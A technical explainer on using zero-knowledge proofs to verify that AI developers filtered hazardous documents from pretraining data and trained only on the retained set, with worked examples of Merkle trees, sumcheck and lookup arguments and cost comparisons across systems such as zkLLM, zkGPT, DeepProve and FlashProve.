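# Zero-knowledge proofs of data filtering and model training at frontier scale

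## What has to be proved and the tools for proving it

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The theory dates from the 1980s, and so far the proofs have been used mainly in blockchains. Researchers have also applied them to machine learning, and *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces that work back to 2017. The proofs are attractive there because companies often want to show what they did with a model or a dataset while keeping both secret.

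One case concerns the text on which developers train large language models. A developer may say that it ran a classifier over everything it had collected, removed whatever the classifier flagged as dangerous, and trained only on the rest. It would like outsiders to believe this, and it would not like to hand over the text or the model. The claim breaks into four statements:

1. The developer fixed a particular raw corpus D, meaning the documents it held before filtering, and cannot now swap it for another.
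2. A particular classifier f scored every document in D.
3. The retained corpus R consists of exactly those documents in D that scored below a threshold t.
4. Every gradient step of the training run used only documents from R. (A gradient step is one small adjustment of the model's weights, computed from a batch of documents.)

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A developer could filter perfectly and then train on the unfiltered copy by mistake. The scoring and the selection together make up the filter statement, which fits on one line:

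R = { d ∈ D : f(d) < t }

The equation states that every retained document scored below t and that every document scoring below t was retained. Only the first condition matters for safety, and a developer could prove it by scoring the retained documents alone. The full equation supports the stronger claim that developers tend to make, that they used this rule and no other to select the training data.

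A hazard filter is a classifier with a threshold. It scores documents for dangerous content, such as instructions for making a weapon, and removes those that score too high before pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text. Developers hope that a model that never read such material will know less about it. Outsiders currently cannot check that a filter ran, because developers rarely publish the corpus and a finished model contains no list of its training data. Testing the model from outside gives only limited evidence, because a developer can hide a model's capabilities. The dataset a developer describes may also not be the one it used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) concluded that developers' claims about training data rest on trust and reputation.

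Cryptographers have paid little attention to data filtering. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) mapped existing proof systems onto the path from raw data to a model's answers. The first gap they identified was between the raw data and the training data. They suggested it could be filled by proving each run of an AI-based filter and then combining the proofs. They knew of no implementation that covered the whole path.

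### Commitments and Merkle trees

The prover, here the developer, makes the claim and produces the proof. The verifier checks the proof, and could be a regulator, an auditor or a foreign government.

The prover begins by publishing a commitment, a short value computed from some data. A commitment should be binding, meaning the prover cannot later substitute other data, and hiding, meaning the value reveals nothing about the data. Commitments are usually built from a cryptographic hash function, H, which turns an input of any length into a short string (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256). Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output, and changing one letter of a document produces a hash that looks unrelated to the original.

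Choi and colleagues commit to a dataset by hashing every document, concatenating the hashes and hashing the result. To check one document against that final hash, a verifier needs the hashes of all the others. They note that a Merkle tree may work better because it lets the prover open a small part of the data at a time.

Suppose a developer's corpus has eight documents, d₁ to d₈. The developer hashes each one to get h₁ to h₈, hashes these in pairs to get h₁₂, h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈, hashes those in pairs to get h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈, and hashes the last two together. The result, called the Merkle root, is the commitment. To show later that d₃ was in the corpus, the developer hands over d₃ and the hashes h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈, which make up the Merkle path. The verifier hashes d₃, combines the result with h₄, then with h₁₂ and then with h₅₆₇₈, and compares the final value with the published root. Doubling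 the corpus adds one hash to the path, so a billion documents need a path of 30 hashes, which is less than a kilobyte.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, 2021) already specifies the same kind of path, called an inclusion proof, for the public logs that record website certificates. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (IETF, 2026), a draft from the body that writes internet standards, puts the paths inside the certificates themselves. Much web text is public, so anyone who suspects that a certain page is in the corpus could hash the page and look for a match among the hashes on a path. The developer can prevent this by attaching a secret random number to each document before hashing it.

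For the filter statement, the developer publishes three commitments: the root of D, a commitment to the classifier's code, its weights and t, and the root of R. Suppose that t is 0.5, that d₃ scores 0.91 and d₆ scores 0.62, and that the other six documents score below 0.5. R then holds d₁, d₂, d₄, d₅, d₇ and d₈, and its root must be computed from those six documents. The developer must prove that it knows documents, weights and scores that together match all three commitments and satisfy the formula. If it leaves d₆ in R, it publishes the root of a seven-document tree, which correct scoring of the committed corpus cannot produce.

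The proof of training then starts from the same root of R, which ties the gradient steps to the filter. Balan and colleagues favour this use of separate proofs for each stage, linked by commitments, over one enormous proof that engineers might have to redesign for every new architecture or data format.

A developer that chooses f after seeing the documents can choose a classifier that passes the ones it wants to keep. A verifier should therefore require the developer to commit to f before the filter runs, and should have some independent evidence of what f does.

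### What makes a proof convincing

ZKProof (2022), a reference document from an open standardisation effort, requires a zero-knowledge proof system to have three properties, and most of the literature uses the same three.

Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement will convince an honest verifier. It has nothing to do with whether the corpus is complete. Soundness means that a verifier accepts a false claim only with negligible probability. Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, sets the limit at 2^−λ, where λ is a security level. At λ = 128, a typical choice, that is about 3 in 10³⁹.

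Spot checks fall far short of this. If a developer hides 100 forbidden documents in a retained corpus of a billion, an auditor with full access who reads 1,000 documents at random has about one chance in 10,000 of finding even one of them. Statistical tests do better. Those of Choi and colleagues caught a range of cheating strategies in experiments on small language models, and the cheapest add about 1.3% to the cost of training. But the verifier has to see the data, the tests offer no guarantee, and a developer can evade them by adding a modest amount of undisclosed text in a few places. Cryptographic proofs are attractive because their soundness does not depend on guessing how the developer might cheat.

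Most practical systems are, strictly speaking, "arguments" rather than proofs, though people usually call both proofs. Convincing arguments for false statements exist, but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computing. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2022), the standard textbook, explains the distinction.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Cryptographers define this precisely with a simulator, an algorithm that has no access to the secret but still produces exchanges the verifier cannot tell from real ones. The verifier could therefore have obtained everything it sees without the prover's secret. The statement being proved is still public, and it can reveal more than a developer would like. Balan and colleagues point out that most systems hide a model's weights but expose its architecture, because the architecture determines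 the equations the verifier checks.

A proof is succinct if it is much shorter, and much faster to check, than the computation it covers. Without succinctness, a regulator would need about as much computing power to check the proof as the developer used for the computation. A system can have either succinctness or zero knowledge without the other. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) complain that blockchain companies routinely label products "zk" when they are succinct but not zero-knowledge.

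In an interactive proof, the verifier sends random challenges that the prover can't predict, and the prover must answer each one before seeing the next. In a non-interactive proof, the prover computes the challenges itself by hashing its earlier messages (the Fiat-Shamir transformation), which produces a single message that anyone can check later.

### Turning a classifier into equations

Proof systems work on equations over a finite field. In the simplest case, the field is the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime, with arithmetic that wraps around at p. If p is 97, then 50 + 60 = 13, and −3 is the same number as 94. The advantage of this arithmetic is that nothing gets rounded.

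To prove a computation, engineers first rewrite it as a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications in the field, and then as a list of constraints. In the format to which ZKProof gives most attention, each constraint has the form A × B = C, where A, B and C are weighted sums of the values in the computation. A toy classifier shows how this goes. It reads two features of a document, x₁ and x₂, multiplies them by secret weights w₁ and w₂, and adds the products to get a score s. Three constraints describe it:

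- w₁ × x₁ = m₁
- w₂ × x₂ = m₂
- (m₁ + m₂) × 1 = s

The threshold takes more work, because a finite field has no natural notion of "less than". Say that t is 10. The developer computes 9 − s and shows that the result fits into four binary digits, that is, lies between 0 and 15. A document with a score of 6 gives 3, which fits. A document with a score of 12 gives −3, which is 94 in this field and does not fit. Each digit b needs the constraint b × (b − 1) = 0, true only of 0 and 1, and one further constraint says that the four digits add up to 9 − s. (With so small a prime the test has a hole: a score of 91 gives −82, which wraps round to 15 and passes. Real systems use far larger primes and keep scores within bounds.)

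So the toy filter needs eight constraints per document, five of them for the comparison. The features, weights, products and digits make up the witness, the private values that the prover knows and the verifier never sees. Protocols such as sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a very large sum to a claim about one random point, let the verifier test all the constraints together rather than one at a time.

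Real classifiers also contain fractions and functions such as the exponential. Engineers use fixed-point quantisation to replace the fractions with scaled whole numbers. For the functions, they use lookup arguments, which prove that a value appears in a fixed table. Quantisation can shift a score slightly, so a document close to the threshold may end up on the other side. The cleanest remedy is for the developer to filter the data with the quantised classifier.

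The computation needed for a proof depends largely on the number of constraints, which grows quickly. The seven networks in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) need between roughly 6,000 and 25 million constraints each, though all are tiny by current standards and the only transformer has a single layer. A filter needs its constraints again for every document, so at a million constraints per document, a billion documents require 10¹⁵.

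The gradient steps are harder still to prove. Peng and colleagues distinguish proofs of inference, which show that a given model produced a given output, from proofs of training, which show that a stated procedure on committed data produced the weights. Scoring documents is inference. Allen and colleagues describe training as long-running, stateful and often randomised, with orders of magnitude more computation than inference.

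### How to read a cost figure

Proving overhead is the time or money needed to produce a proof, divided by that needed to run the computation itself. Balan and colleagues give figures for VeriML, which checks training by proving randomly chosen iterations. For a small image-recognition network and batches of 128 images, the ordinary computation took 1.523 seconds and the proof took 16.7 seconds, an overhead of about 11.

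A low overhead for the prover need not save the verifier much work. Even in this simple case, checking the VeriML proof took 1.231 seconds, only a fifth less than redoing the computation. The factor of 11 also applies only to the sample of the work that VeriML proves. A developer that proved one iteration in a hundred at that rate would add about 11% to its computing costs, but would get a weaker guarantee than if it proved every iteration.

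An overhead also means little until one multiplies it by something. At a factor of 1,000, a filter that costs $10,000 to run would cost $10 million to prove. A training run that costs $100 million would cost $100 billion. (These are invented figures, but the gap between them is the reason to keep the filter and the training run apart when talking about feasibility.)

Comparing published figures directly is usually misleading, because hardware, batch sizes and networks differ. *NanoZK* (2026) reports measurements of its own system on a 2.4 GHz server processor and on a faster desktop chip, and warns against comparing the two sets cell for cell. Figures from different papers are even less likely to be comparable. Balan and colleagues list a system called zkDL that proves a training update in under a second, but it runs on graphics processors, with batches of 64 and a different network from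 VeriML's. A faster system can also need more memory. In a benchmark that Balan and colleagues cite, one proof system needed about 50 seconds for a network with 15 million parameters and another needed 275, but at 11 million parameters the faster one took 42 GB of memory and the slower one 19 GB.

Some headline figures do not measure a complete proof. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, but its proving times are reasonable estimates, made by timing individual operations on one graphics processor and adding them up according to each model's size. It reports commitment time separately. Figures labelled "overhead" may not compare proving with running the network. *Bionetta* (2025) charts "relative resources overhead" with its own prover as the baseline, so the chart compares proof systems with each other and does not show how much slower any of them is than running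 the network. ZKProof asks for a best effort to compare "apples to apples", which the field is still some way from achieving.

Still, proving has clearly become faster over the long run. Thaler recalls that naive implementations of the early theory would have taken a prover trillions of years even for very short computations.

### What no proof of this kind shows

No proof can show that the raw corpus was complete. A proof covers only D, the documents to which the developer committed, so a developer could leave documents out of D and its proofs about D would still be valid. Choi and colleagues met the same limit in their memorisation tests, since a verifier cannot test a model for documents it does not know about. Cryptography also cannot establish that the data is accurate. As Allen and colleagues point out, it can establish that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that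 it rained. Most systems do not establish even the source of their data. According to *ZKPROV* (2025), earlier work on verifiable machine learning assumes that all the training data was authorised for use.

If the developer proves the gradient steps as well as the filter, documents in a hidden folder cannot enter that training run. The proof must then also cover the starting weights, because otherwise the developer could start from a model that had already learned from the hidden folder, and every later step would still verify. If the developer proves only the filter, nothing connects R to the model, so the developer could still have trained the model on the hidden folder.

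A proof also cannot establish that the classifier is accurate. It can show that f gave a document a score of 0.2, but the document may still be a working recipe for a nerve agent. If f misses a tenth of the dangerous documents, that tenth ends up in R with a valid proof. A developer acting in bad faith could also reword dangerous documents until they scored below t, and only then commit to the corpus. Measuring how often f is wrong requires documents that experts have labelled. The verifier can supply its own labelled documents and ask the developer to prove how the committed f scores them.

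## How zkLLM turns a transformer into equations a verifier can check

The toy classifier had two weights, but a hazard filter that reads whole documents may use a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, with hundreds of millions of weights. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) presented the first proof system designed specifically for large language models. In its setting, a company publishes a model's architecture and commits to its secret weights. A regulator sends a prompt, and the company proves that the model's answer came from those weights. Proving a classifier's score takes the same steps. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) made several of these steps more efficient.

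A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a row of numbers. A document of 512 tokens becomes a table with 512 rows, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer works roughly like this:

1. Normalisation rescales every row so that its numbers stay within a steady range.
2. Three matrix products turn each row into a query, a key and a value.
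3. Another product compares every query with every key, which gives a score for each pair of tokens.
4. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
5. The layer uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the table.
6. The layer normalises again, applies a matrix product, an activation function and another matrix product, and adds the result to the table.

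The scoring, softmax and averaging together are called "attention". A layer performs attention several times in parallel, in separate "heads". Matrix products and additions work well in a finite field, but normalisation, softmax, activation functions and the fractions used throughout a neural network do not.

### Integers in place of fractions

zkLLM multiplies every weight and every input by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, and rounds to a whole number. So 0.5 becomes 32,768 and −0.25 becomes −16,384. Their product is −536,870,912, which is too large by a factor of 65,536 because both numbers carried the scale. Dividing by 65,536 gives −8,192, which stands for −0.125, the right answer. The field has about 2²⁵⁴ elements, so there is plenty of room before anything wraps around.

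The division is awkward because it usually leaves a remainder. The developer supplies the quotient and the remainder and proves two facts about them. First, 65,536 times the quotient, plus the remainder, equals the original number, which is an ordinary field equation. Second, the remainder lies between −32,768 and 32,767, which requires a range check. A transformer rounds millions of numbers for a single document, so range checks account for a large part of the proof's computation.

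The rounding does little harm to a model on average. Sun and colleagues found that perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 26.56 to 26.65 for a model with 125 million parameters and from 6.520 to 6.528 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. *NanoZK* reports a drift below 10⁻⁴ from its own 16-bit tables. But perplexity is an average over a lot of text, so these figures are weak evidence of how rounding affects individual documents that score close to a filter's threshold.

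### Checking a matrix product

Suppose a developer, working in the field with p = 97, has committed to three matrices and claims that A × B = C:

- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4).
- B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

To check one sum in place of all four entries of C, the verifier picks two random numbers, say u = 3 and v = 5, and uses them to blend the matrices. Rows get the weights 1 − u and u, here −2 and 3, and columns get the weights 1 − v and v, here −4 and 5. Blending the rows of A gives (7, 8), and blending the columns of B gives (10, 12). Blending C both ways gives 166, which is 69 in this field. If C is correct, 7 × 10 + 8 × 12 must also equal 166, and it does.

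In a real model that sum has thousands of terms, and the verifier may not see them. Sumcheck deals with both problems. The developer writes (7, 8) as the line 7 + k and (10, 12) as the line 10 + 2k, which give the right entries at k = 0 and k = 1. It multiplies the lines together and sends the three coefficients of the result:

g(k) = (7 + k)(10 + 2k) = 70 + 24k + 2k²

The verifier then does the following:

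1. It checks that g(0) + g(1) matches the blended value of C. Here 70 + 96 = 166, or 69.
2. It picks another random number, say k = 4, and computes g(4) = 198, which is 4 in this field.
3. It obtains the values of the two lines at k = 4, which are 11 and 18, and checks that their product is also 4. Since 11 × 18 = 198, it accepts.

Suppose the developer had changed the 50 in C to 51. The blended value of C becomes 181, which is 84 modulo 97. The true g adds up to 69, so the developer has to send a different polynomial that adds up to 84, such as 70 + 39k + 2k². At k = 4 this polynomial gives 64, but 11 × 18 is still 4, so the verifier rejects the proof. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the false one passes for at most two of the 97 possible values of k. The blending would also hide the error if u or v happened to be 0. In a field of realistic size, the chance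 of either is negligible. *zkLLMPoT* counts 1,926 separate arguments in the proof for one model with 1.3 billion parameters, and puts the security of the whole proof at about 127 bits.

The numbers 11 and 18 have to come from the committed matrices, or the developer could invent them. zkLLM uses a polynomial commitment, which lets the developer prove the value of a committed matrix at one blended point without revealing the rest. If B holds the model's weights, this proves the claim about B. A holds the output of the previous operation, so the claim about A becomes the next thing to prove. The proof runs backwards through the model in this way, from the final score to the document. The regulator in zkLLM wrote the prompt, so it can check the last claim directly. But a filter's documents are secret, so the developer would need a commitment to each one and a proof that the committed text matches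 the text committed to by the Merkle root.

Sumcheck alone is neither zero-knowledge nor succinct, and cryptographers get both properties by combining it with commitments (ZKProof, 2020). The coefficients of g, for example, depend on secret weights, so a system that must hide the weights adds a random mask to each polynomial. Qu and colleagues say this masking can be added to their protocol.

The verifier has little to compute because the blending shrinks each matrix before the multiplication starts. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, but after blending, only a single sum of 4,096 terms remains. Sumcheck halves that sum in each round, so it finishes in 12 rounds, and the verifier handles one short polynomial per round. Checking the commitments takes more work, but this grows only with the square root of the matrix's size. The developer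 still has to multiply the matrices once to get the answer. Sumcheck then adds work in proportion to the number of entries, about 34 million for the two matrices, although each operation is on a very large number and so takes more computation than a GPU's usual arithmetic.

Most of that added work goes into the blending. Qu and colleagues sped it up by grouping the multiplications, skipping the zeros that pad each matrix to a power of two, and precomputing products with small integers. On a single processor thread, these changes cut the time to prove all the matrix products in GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, from 9.8 seconds to 1.5.

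### Functions that need a table

ReLU, the simplest common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. No short formula made of additions and multiplications does this in a finite field, because negative numbers aren't distinct from positive ones there. Modulo 97, for example, −3 and 94 are the same number. A polynomial that matched ReLU on every 16-bit number would need tens of thousands of terms. GELU, a smoother function that GPT-2 uses, is no easier to express. Normalisation requires a division and a square root, and softmax requires exponentials and a division. Older systems broke each number into binary digits, as the toy filter did for its threshold, so the work of proving grew with the number of digits.

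A lookup argument replaces a formula with a public table that lists every allowed input next to its output. The developer proves that each input-output pair in its secret data appears in the table. In zkLLM's version, called tlookup, the verifier picks a random number α, and the developer merges each input x and output y into one number, x + αy. The developer then has to show that every number in S, the secret list of merged pairs, also occurs in T, the public list of merged table entries.

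Say that S is 3, 3, 5 and T is 3, 4, 5, 6. The developer counts how often each entry of T occurs in S, which gives 2, 0, 1, 0. These counts make the following equation true for any X that avoids division by zero:

1/(X+3) + 1/(X+3) + 1/(X+5) = 2/(X+3) + 0/(X+4) + 1/(X+5) + 0/(X+6)

If S contained a 7, the left side would include 1/(X+7), and no set of counts could produce that term on the right. The verifier tests the equation at one random X and uses sumcheck to verify the two sums. The fractions can be computed independently, which suits a GPU, whereas earlier lookup arguments were largely sequential, according to Sun and colleagues. The verifier should build the table itself, because otherwise the developer could change the function by changing the table.

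Peng and colleagues note that the size of a lookup table grows exponentially with the number of bits in the input, and that the usual remedy is to split the input into smaller pieces. zkLLM does this when it combines ReLU with the rescaling that follows a matrix product. If the quotient and remainder from the rescaling have 16 bits each, a single table would need 4.3 billion entries. Two tables, one for the quotient and its ReLU and another for the range of the remainder, need 131,072 entries in total.

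For normalisation, zkLLM uses one lookup to shrink the variance of a row to a manageable size and another to find the inverse of its square root. Qu and colleagues found a neater way to handle roots and divisions. The developer computes the answer however it likes, supplies it as "advice", and proves only that it is correct. If it claims that the square root of 28 rounds to 5, it shows that

(2 × 5 − 1)² ≤ 4 × 28 ≤ (2 × 5 + 1)² − 1

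or 81 ≤ 112 ≤ 120. A claim of 6 would require 121 ≤ 112. One range check replaces what some earlier systems did with hundreds or thousands of constraints.

### Softmax

Softmax is harder than the other functions because each output depends on a whole row of scores. It divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials in the row. A table listing every possible row of just 32 scores, at 16 bits each, would need 2⁵¹² entries.

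zkLLM's method, zkAttn, first removes the division. Subtracting the same number from every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged, a property called shift invariance. The developer picks the shift that makes the exponentials add up to 1. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, the shift is about 2.408. The shifted scores are −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408, and their exponentials are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. These already add up to 1, so they are the softmax.

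Next, zkAttn splits each exponential across small tables, using the fact that the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. In decimal digits, the last value would be

exp(−2.408) = exp(−2) × exp(−0.4) × exp(−0.00) × exp(−0.008)

Four tables with ten entries each can replace one table with 10,000. zkLLM uses five tables of 65,536 entries because two multiplications have left the scores with a much larger scale. The three lowest digits barely affect the result, so zkLLM treats their exponentials as 1 and checks only that the digits are in range. The same tables work for GELU because GELU is close to z × sigmoid(1.702z), and the sigmoid of a number is the softmax of that number and 0.

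The developer proves that each row of outputs adds up to 1, within a small tolerance. It uses this check because proving the shift calculation directly would require a logarithm. A wrong shift would multiply the whole row by some factor and throw off the sum. The tolerance is necessary because the shift and the table entries are rounded. Sun and colleagues put the total error at about 10⁻² per row, which they compare to the rounding error of the half-precision numbers that language models often use.

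That tolerance is probably good enough for checking a chatbot's answer, but it is a small weakness in a filter because several slightly different shifts can pass the check. A dishonest developer could try them until a document just above the threshold fell below it. zkGPT avoids this by subtracting the largest score in the row, looking up the exponentials and proving the division with a range check, so that only one answer is accepted.

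### Fewer roundings and a wider circuit

After these improvements, range checks were the bottleneck in zkGPT. Qu and colleagues reduced their number through constraint fusion. To find the standard deviation of a row, earlier systems rounded after computing the mean, the variance and the square root, and each rounding needed its own range check. Constraint fusion substitutes the exact formulas for the mean and variance into the last step, multiplies out the divisions and rounds once. This roughly halves the number of roundings in normalisation and GELU, and it never increases the numerical error. Some fusions are not worthwhile. For example, an exponential needs a whole number to look up in its table, so the rounding before it has to stay.

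The other improvement, circuit squeeze, lets more of the proof run in parallel. A proof that runs backwards through a model consists of many small sumchecks, and each one has to wait for the one before it, so processor cores are idle much of the time. But the developer has already run the model and committed to all the rounded intermediate results, so it can check that layer 7 correctly transformed its committed input at the same time as it checks layer 3. Circuit squeeze places these checks side by side, which turns a long, narrow circuit into a short, wide one.

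zkGPT proved a run of GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor using both constraint fusion and circuit squeeze. It took 33.2 seconds without constraint fusion and 36.5 seconds without circuit squeeze.

### What the proofs cost

In 2024, zkLLM was a large step up in scale. Sun and colleagues ran it on a single A100, a data-centre GPU, with inputs of 2,048 tokens:

| Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
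|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 74 seconds | 141 kB | 0.3 seconds |
| OPT, 13 billion parameters | 713 seconds | 160 kB | 3.7 seconds |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds | 188 kB | 4.0 seconds |

The model grew about a hundredfold from the first row to the second, but the proving time grew only tenfold. The developer also had to commit to the weights once, which took up to 21 minutes for the largest models. zkLLM was research code. A note on the project, *Message for the Web3/Blockchain Community Regarding zkLLM*, says that it was designed with AI regulation in mind and isn't guaranteed to pass a security audit.

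zkGPT's time for GPT-2 was slightly worse than zkLLM's, which took 15.8 seconds on an A100. Qu and colleagues argue that theirs is the more efficient system, because the GPU has 30 times the raw computing power of their processor. That ratio is a poor guide, since it counts floating-point operations, which these proofs hardly use. Their matrix benchmark also has only 32 rows, one per token, so the 21.8 seconds should not be set beside the times in the table.

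In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) cite zkLLM's 15-minute proving time as an example of an unacceptable delay. They blame the computationally heavy cryptography that such systems apply to every elementary step, which typically makes proving a computation at least 1,000 times as much work as running it. They are concerned with users waiting for an answer. No user is waiting for a data filter to finish, so a developer can spread the proofs over many machines and weeks, though it still has to pay for all of them.

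The costs are distributed very differently from those of running a model. Large matrix products take up most of an ordinary run, but they are the part that sumcheck handles best. *zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, breaks down its estimates for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. For a 512-token input, the total is 41 to 59 seconds:

- Softmax takes 56 to 64% of the proving time.
- The products inside attention take 4.6 to 10.3 seconds.
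- All the other matrix products together take 4.1 to 6.0 seconds.
- Activation functions take 3.0 to 5.0 seconds.
- Normalisation takes 2.6 to 3.1 seconds.

Softmax accounts for most of the work because attention compares every token with every other token. At 512 tokens, each head has 512 × 512 scores, or 262,144. A layer with 32 heads has 8.4 million, and each score needs several lookups. Quadrupling the length to 2,048 tokens gives each head 4.2 million scores, 16 times as many, while the work outside attention only quadruples. When Sun and colleagues timed attention separately on inputs of 128 to 4,096 tokens, they also found that length mattered far more than model size.

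This is a reason to split long documents into passages before filtering them. Four passages of 512 tokens need a quarter as many scores as one passage of 2,048. But the classifier then processes each passage separately, so it may miss a dangerous procedure whose individual steps are harmless.

### The model that the proof covers

All these systems prove facts about an integer version of a model. A GPU normally runs the model in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently and can give slightly different results depending on the order in which it adds numbers. Qu and colleagues call this the main limitation of zkGPT. If a company serves the floating-point model to its customers, a proof about the integer version does not quite show where their answers came from. The problem is worse in training, because small differences can build up over many steps.

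For a filter, the developer can avoid the problem by running the quantised classifier itself over the corpus, since f does not have to use floating-point numbers. The commitment to f must then cover the scales, tables and rounding rules as well as the integer weights. If the integer version scores a document 0.49 where the original would have scored it 0.51, that counts as an ordinary error of f and does not affect the proof.

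The rules have to fix every output exactly. zkLLM's softmax check tolerates small errors, so it would not define f exactly, while zkGPT's range checks allow only one result for each rounding. The developer also has to run the integer program over the whole corpus, even if its GPUs would run the floating-point version faster.

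## DeepProve and the speed of inference proofs today

The cost of proving a filter depends mainly on how many tokens a prover can process per second. In 2024, zkLLM proved about 2.6 tokens per second for a 13-billion-parameter model on one A100. The fastest systems of late 2026 prove roughly 40 to 110 tokens per second on one GPU, for models that use 16 to 32 billion parameters per token.

### Proving a whole sequence at once

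A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Proving every step separately would repeat most of the work. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by starting the proof after the model has finished writing. If the prompt is "The cat" and the answer is "sat down", the developer runs all four words through the model in a single pass. Each position takes in only the words up to that point, so the pass gives the same predictions as the model made when it wrote the answer. The proof shows that the developer computed the pass correctly, and that the top prediction was "sat" after "cat" and "down" after "sat".

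A filter reads a document in one pass without generating text. DeepProve's rates measure this reading step, so they carry over fairly directly to a filter built on the same model.

Gailly and colleagues report CPU proving rates of 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and 86 for the smallest Gemma 3 (270 million). Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists two machines behind these rates, one with a Ryzen 9 and one with an EPYC 9254 server processor. The Ryzen apparently produced the peak rates, since a 24-core server reached only about 128 and 64. Gailly and colleagues raised the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work over several machines, but they report that figure without a machine count, so the rate per machine is unknown.

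Xia and colleagues reran the Gemma 3 test on 24 processor threads and got 57 tokens a minute, close to the published 64. Their rate excludes the time spent running the quantised model to produce the intermediate values that the proof needs, and the published rates probably do too. That step took two-thirds of the total time. The whole job took 1,615 seconds for 512 tokens, or 19 tokens a minute. Lagrange Labs, the company behind the system, lists 27 tokens a minute on its *DeepProve* code page for Gemma 3 at the same length on a 24-core server.

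The claim that DeepProve is 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems also depends on how tokens are counted. The code page lists zkGPT at 0.05 tokens per second, which counts only the one token the model wrote during a proof of about 22 seconds. But that proof appears to cover 32 tokens of input, and input tokens are the relevant measure for a filter. By that measure, zkGPT handled about 1.5 tokens per second and DeepProve 2.9, on different processors, so DeepProve was about twice as fast.

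### Splitting one proof and merging many

Adding processor cores speeds up a prover only up to a point. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) ran zkGPT on a 192-core machine and found no gain beyond 16 threads. The prover uses far more data than fits in the processor's fast memory, so extra threads mostly wait for main memory. Going from 64 to 256 tokens raised peak memory from 240 GB to 532 GB. The 64-token proof took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long as running the model.

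zkComposer cuts this single large proof into pieces, each covering a few layers of the model or a stretch of the input:

1. The developer runs the model and commits to the values at every boundary between pieces.
2. It proves each piece separately. Neighbouring pieces use the same commitment, so the output of one must equal the input of the next.
3. Random masks hide the boundary values. The architecture fixes how often the proofs will open each commitment, so the developer knows in advance how much masking it needs.

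After the first step, the pieces are independent and can be proved at the same time. With 12 pieces, zkComposer was 2.87 times as fast as zkGPT on 16 cores and 4.83 times as fast on 192. Splitting the input as well raised the speedup to 6.84 times. Proving the pieces one after another instead reduced peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1.

A filter benefits less from the parallelism because it can already prove separate documents in parallel. Memory limits how many it can prove at once. Each proof takes 240 GB, so a 755 GB machine has room for three. The memory saving would therefore probably matter more than finishing each proof sooner.

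Proving documents separately leaves the verifier with a huge number of proofs. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) addresses a smaller version of this problem. Its compiler breaks a model into basic operations, proves each one and merges the proofs by adding them with random weights. The method it builds on merges proofs one by one, but ZKTorch can merge any two partial results, so the merging can run in parallel. On the same machine, ZKTorch took 599 seconds to prove GPT-2, compared with 3,601 seconds for an older compiler, ZKML. Checking ZKTorch's proof took 12 seconds.

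That is slow next to DeepProve, but ZKTorch supports 61 types of layer and covers image and speech models as well as transformers, so a developer could change its classifier without waiting for cryptographers to write a new protocol. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) take the same modular approach to language models in *OpenLLM*, with a reusable proof for each kind of operation. They report proofs that are smaller and take less computation to check than those of earlier systems, but describe speed only as "competitive" with interactive protocols.

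### Large models on a single GPU

Two systems published in November 2026 are much faster than any of these. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets users check which model answered them. It proves inference for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion per token. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes the other system and compares the two. FlashProve proves 111 tokens per second on an H100 GPU when it handles 24 passages of 1,024 tokens together. Sable proves 44 tokens per second for Qwen2.5-32B on an RTX PRO 6000, taking 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens.

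Much of the speed comes from working with smaller numbers. FlashProve uses a 64-bit field and Sable a 31-bit one, compared with about 255 bits in zkLLM, and both commit to data with hashes instead of elliptic curves. Values in Sable's field wrap around at about 2 billion, so Sable has to prove bounds that keep every result below that. Both systems also produce larger proofs. FlashProve's take up about 19 MB and Sable's 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens, compared with less than 200 kB for zkLLM.

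Generating Sable's proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. The overhead of at least 1,000 times that Anchuri and colleagues called typical is therefore out of date for large models on GPUs.

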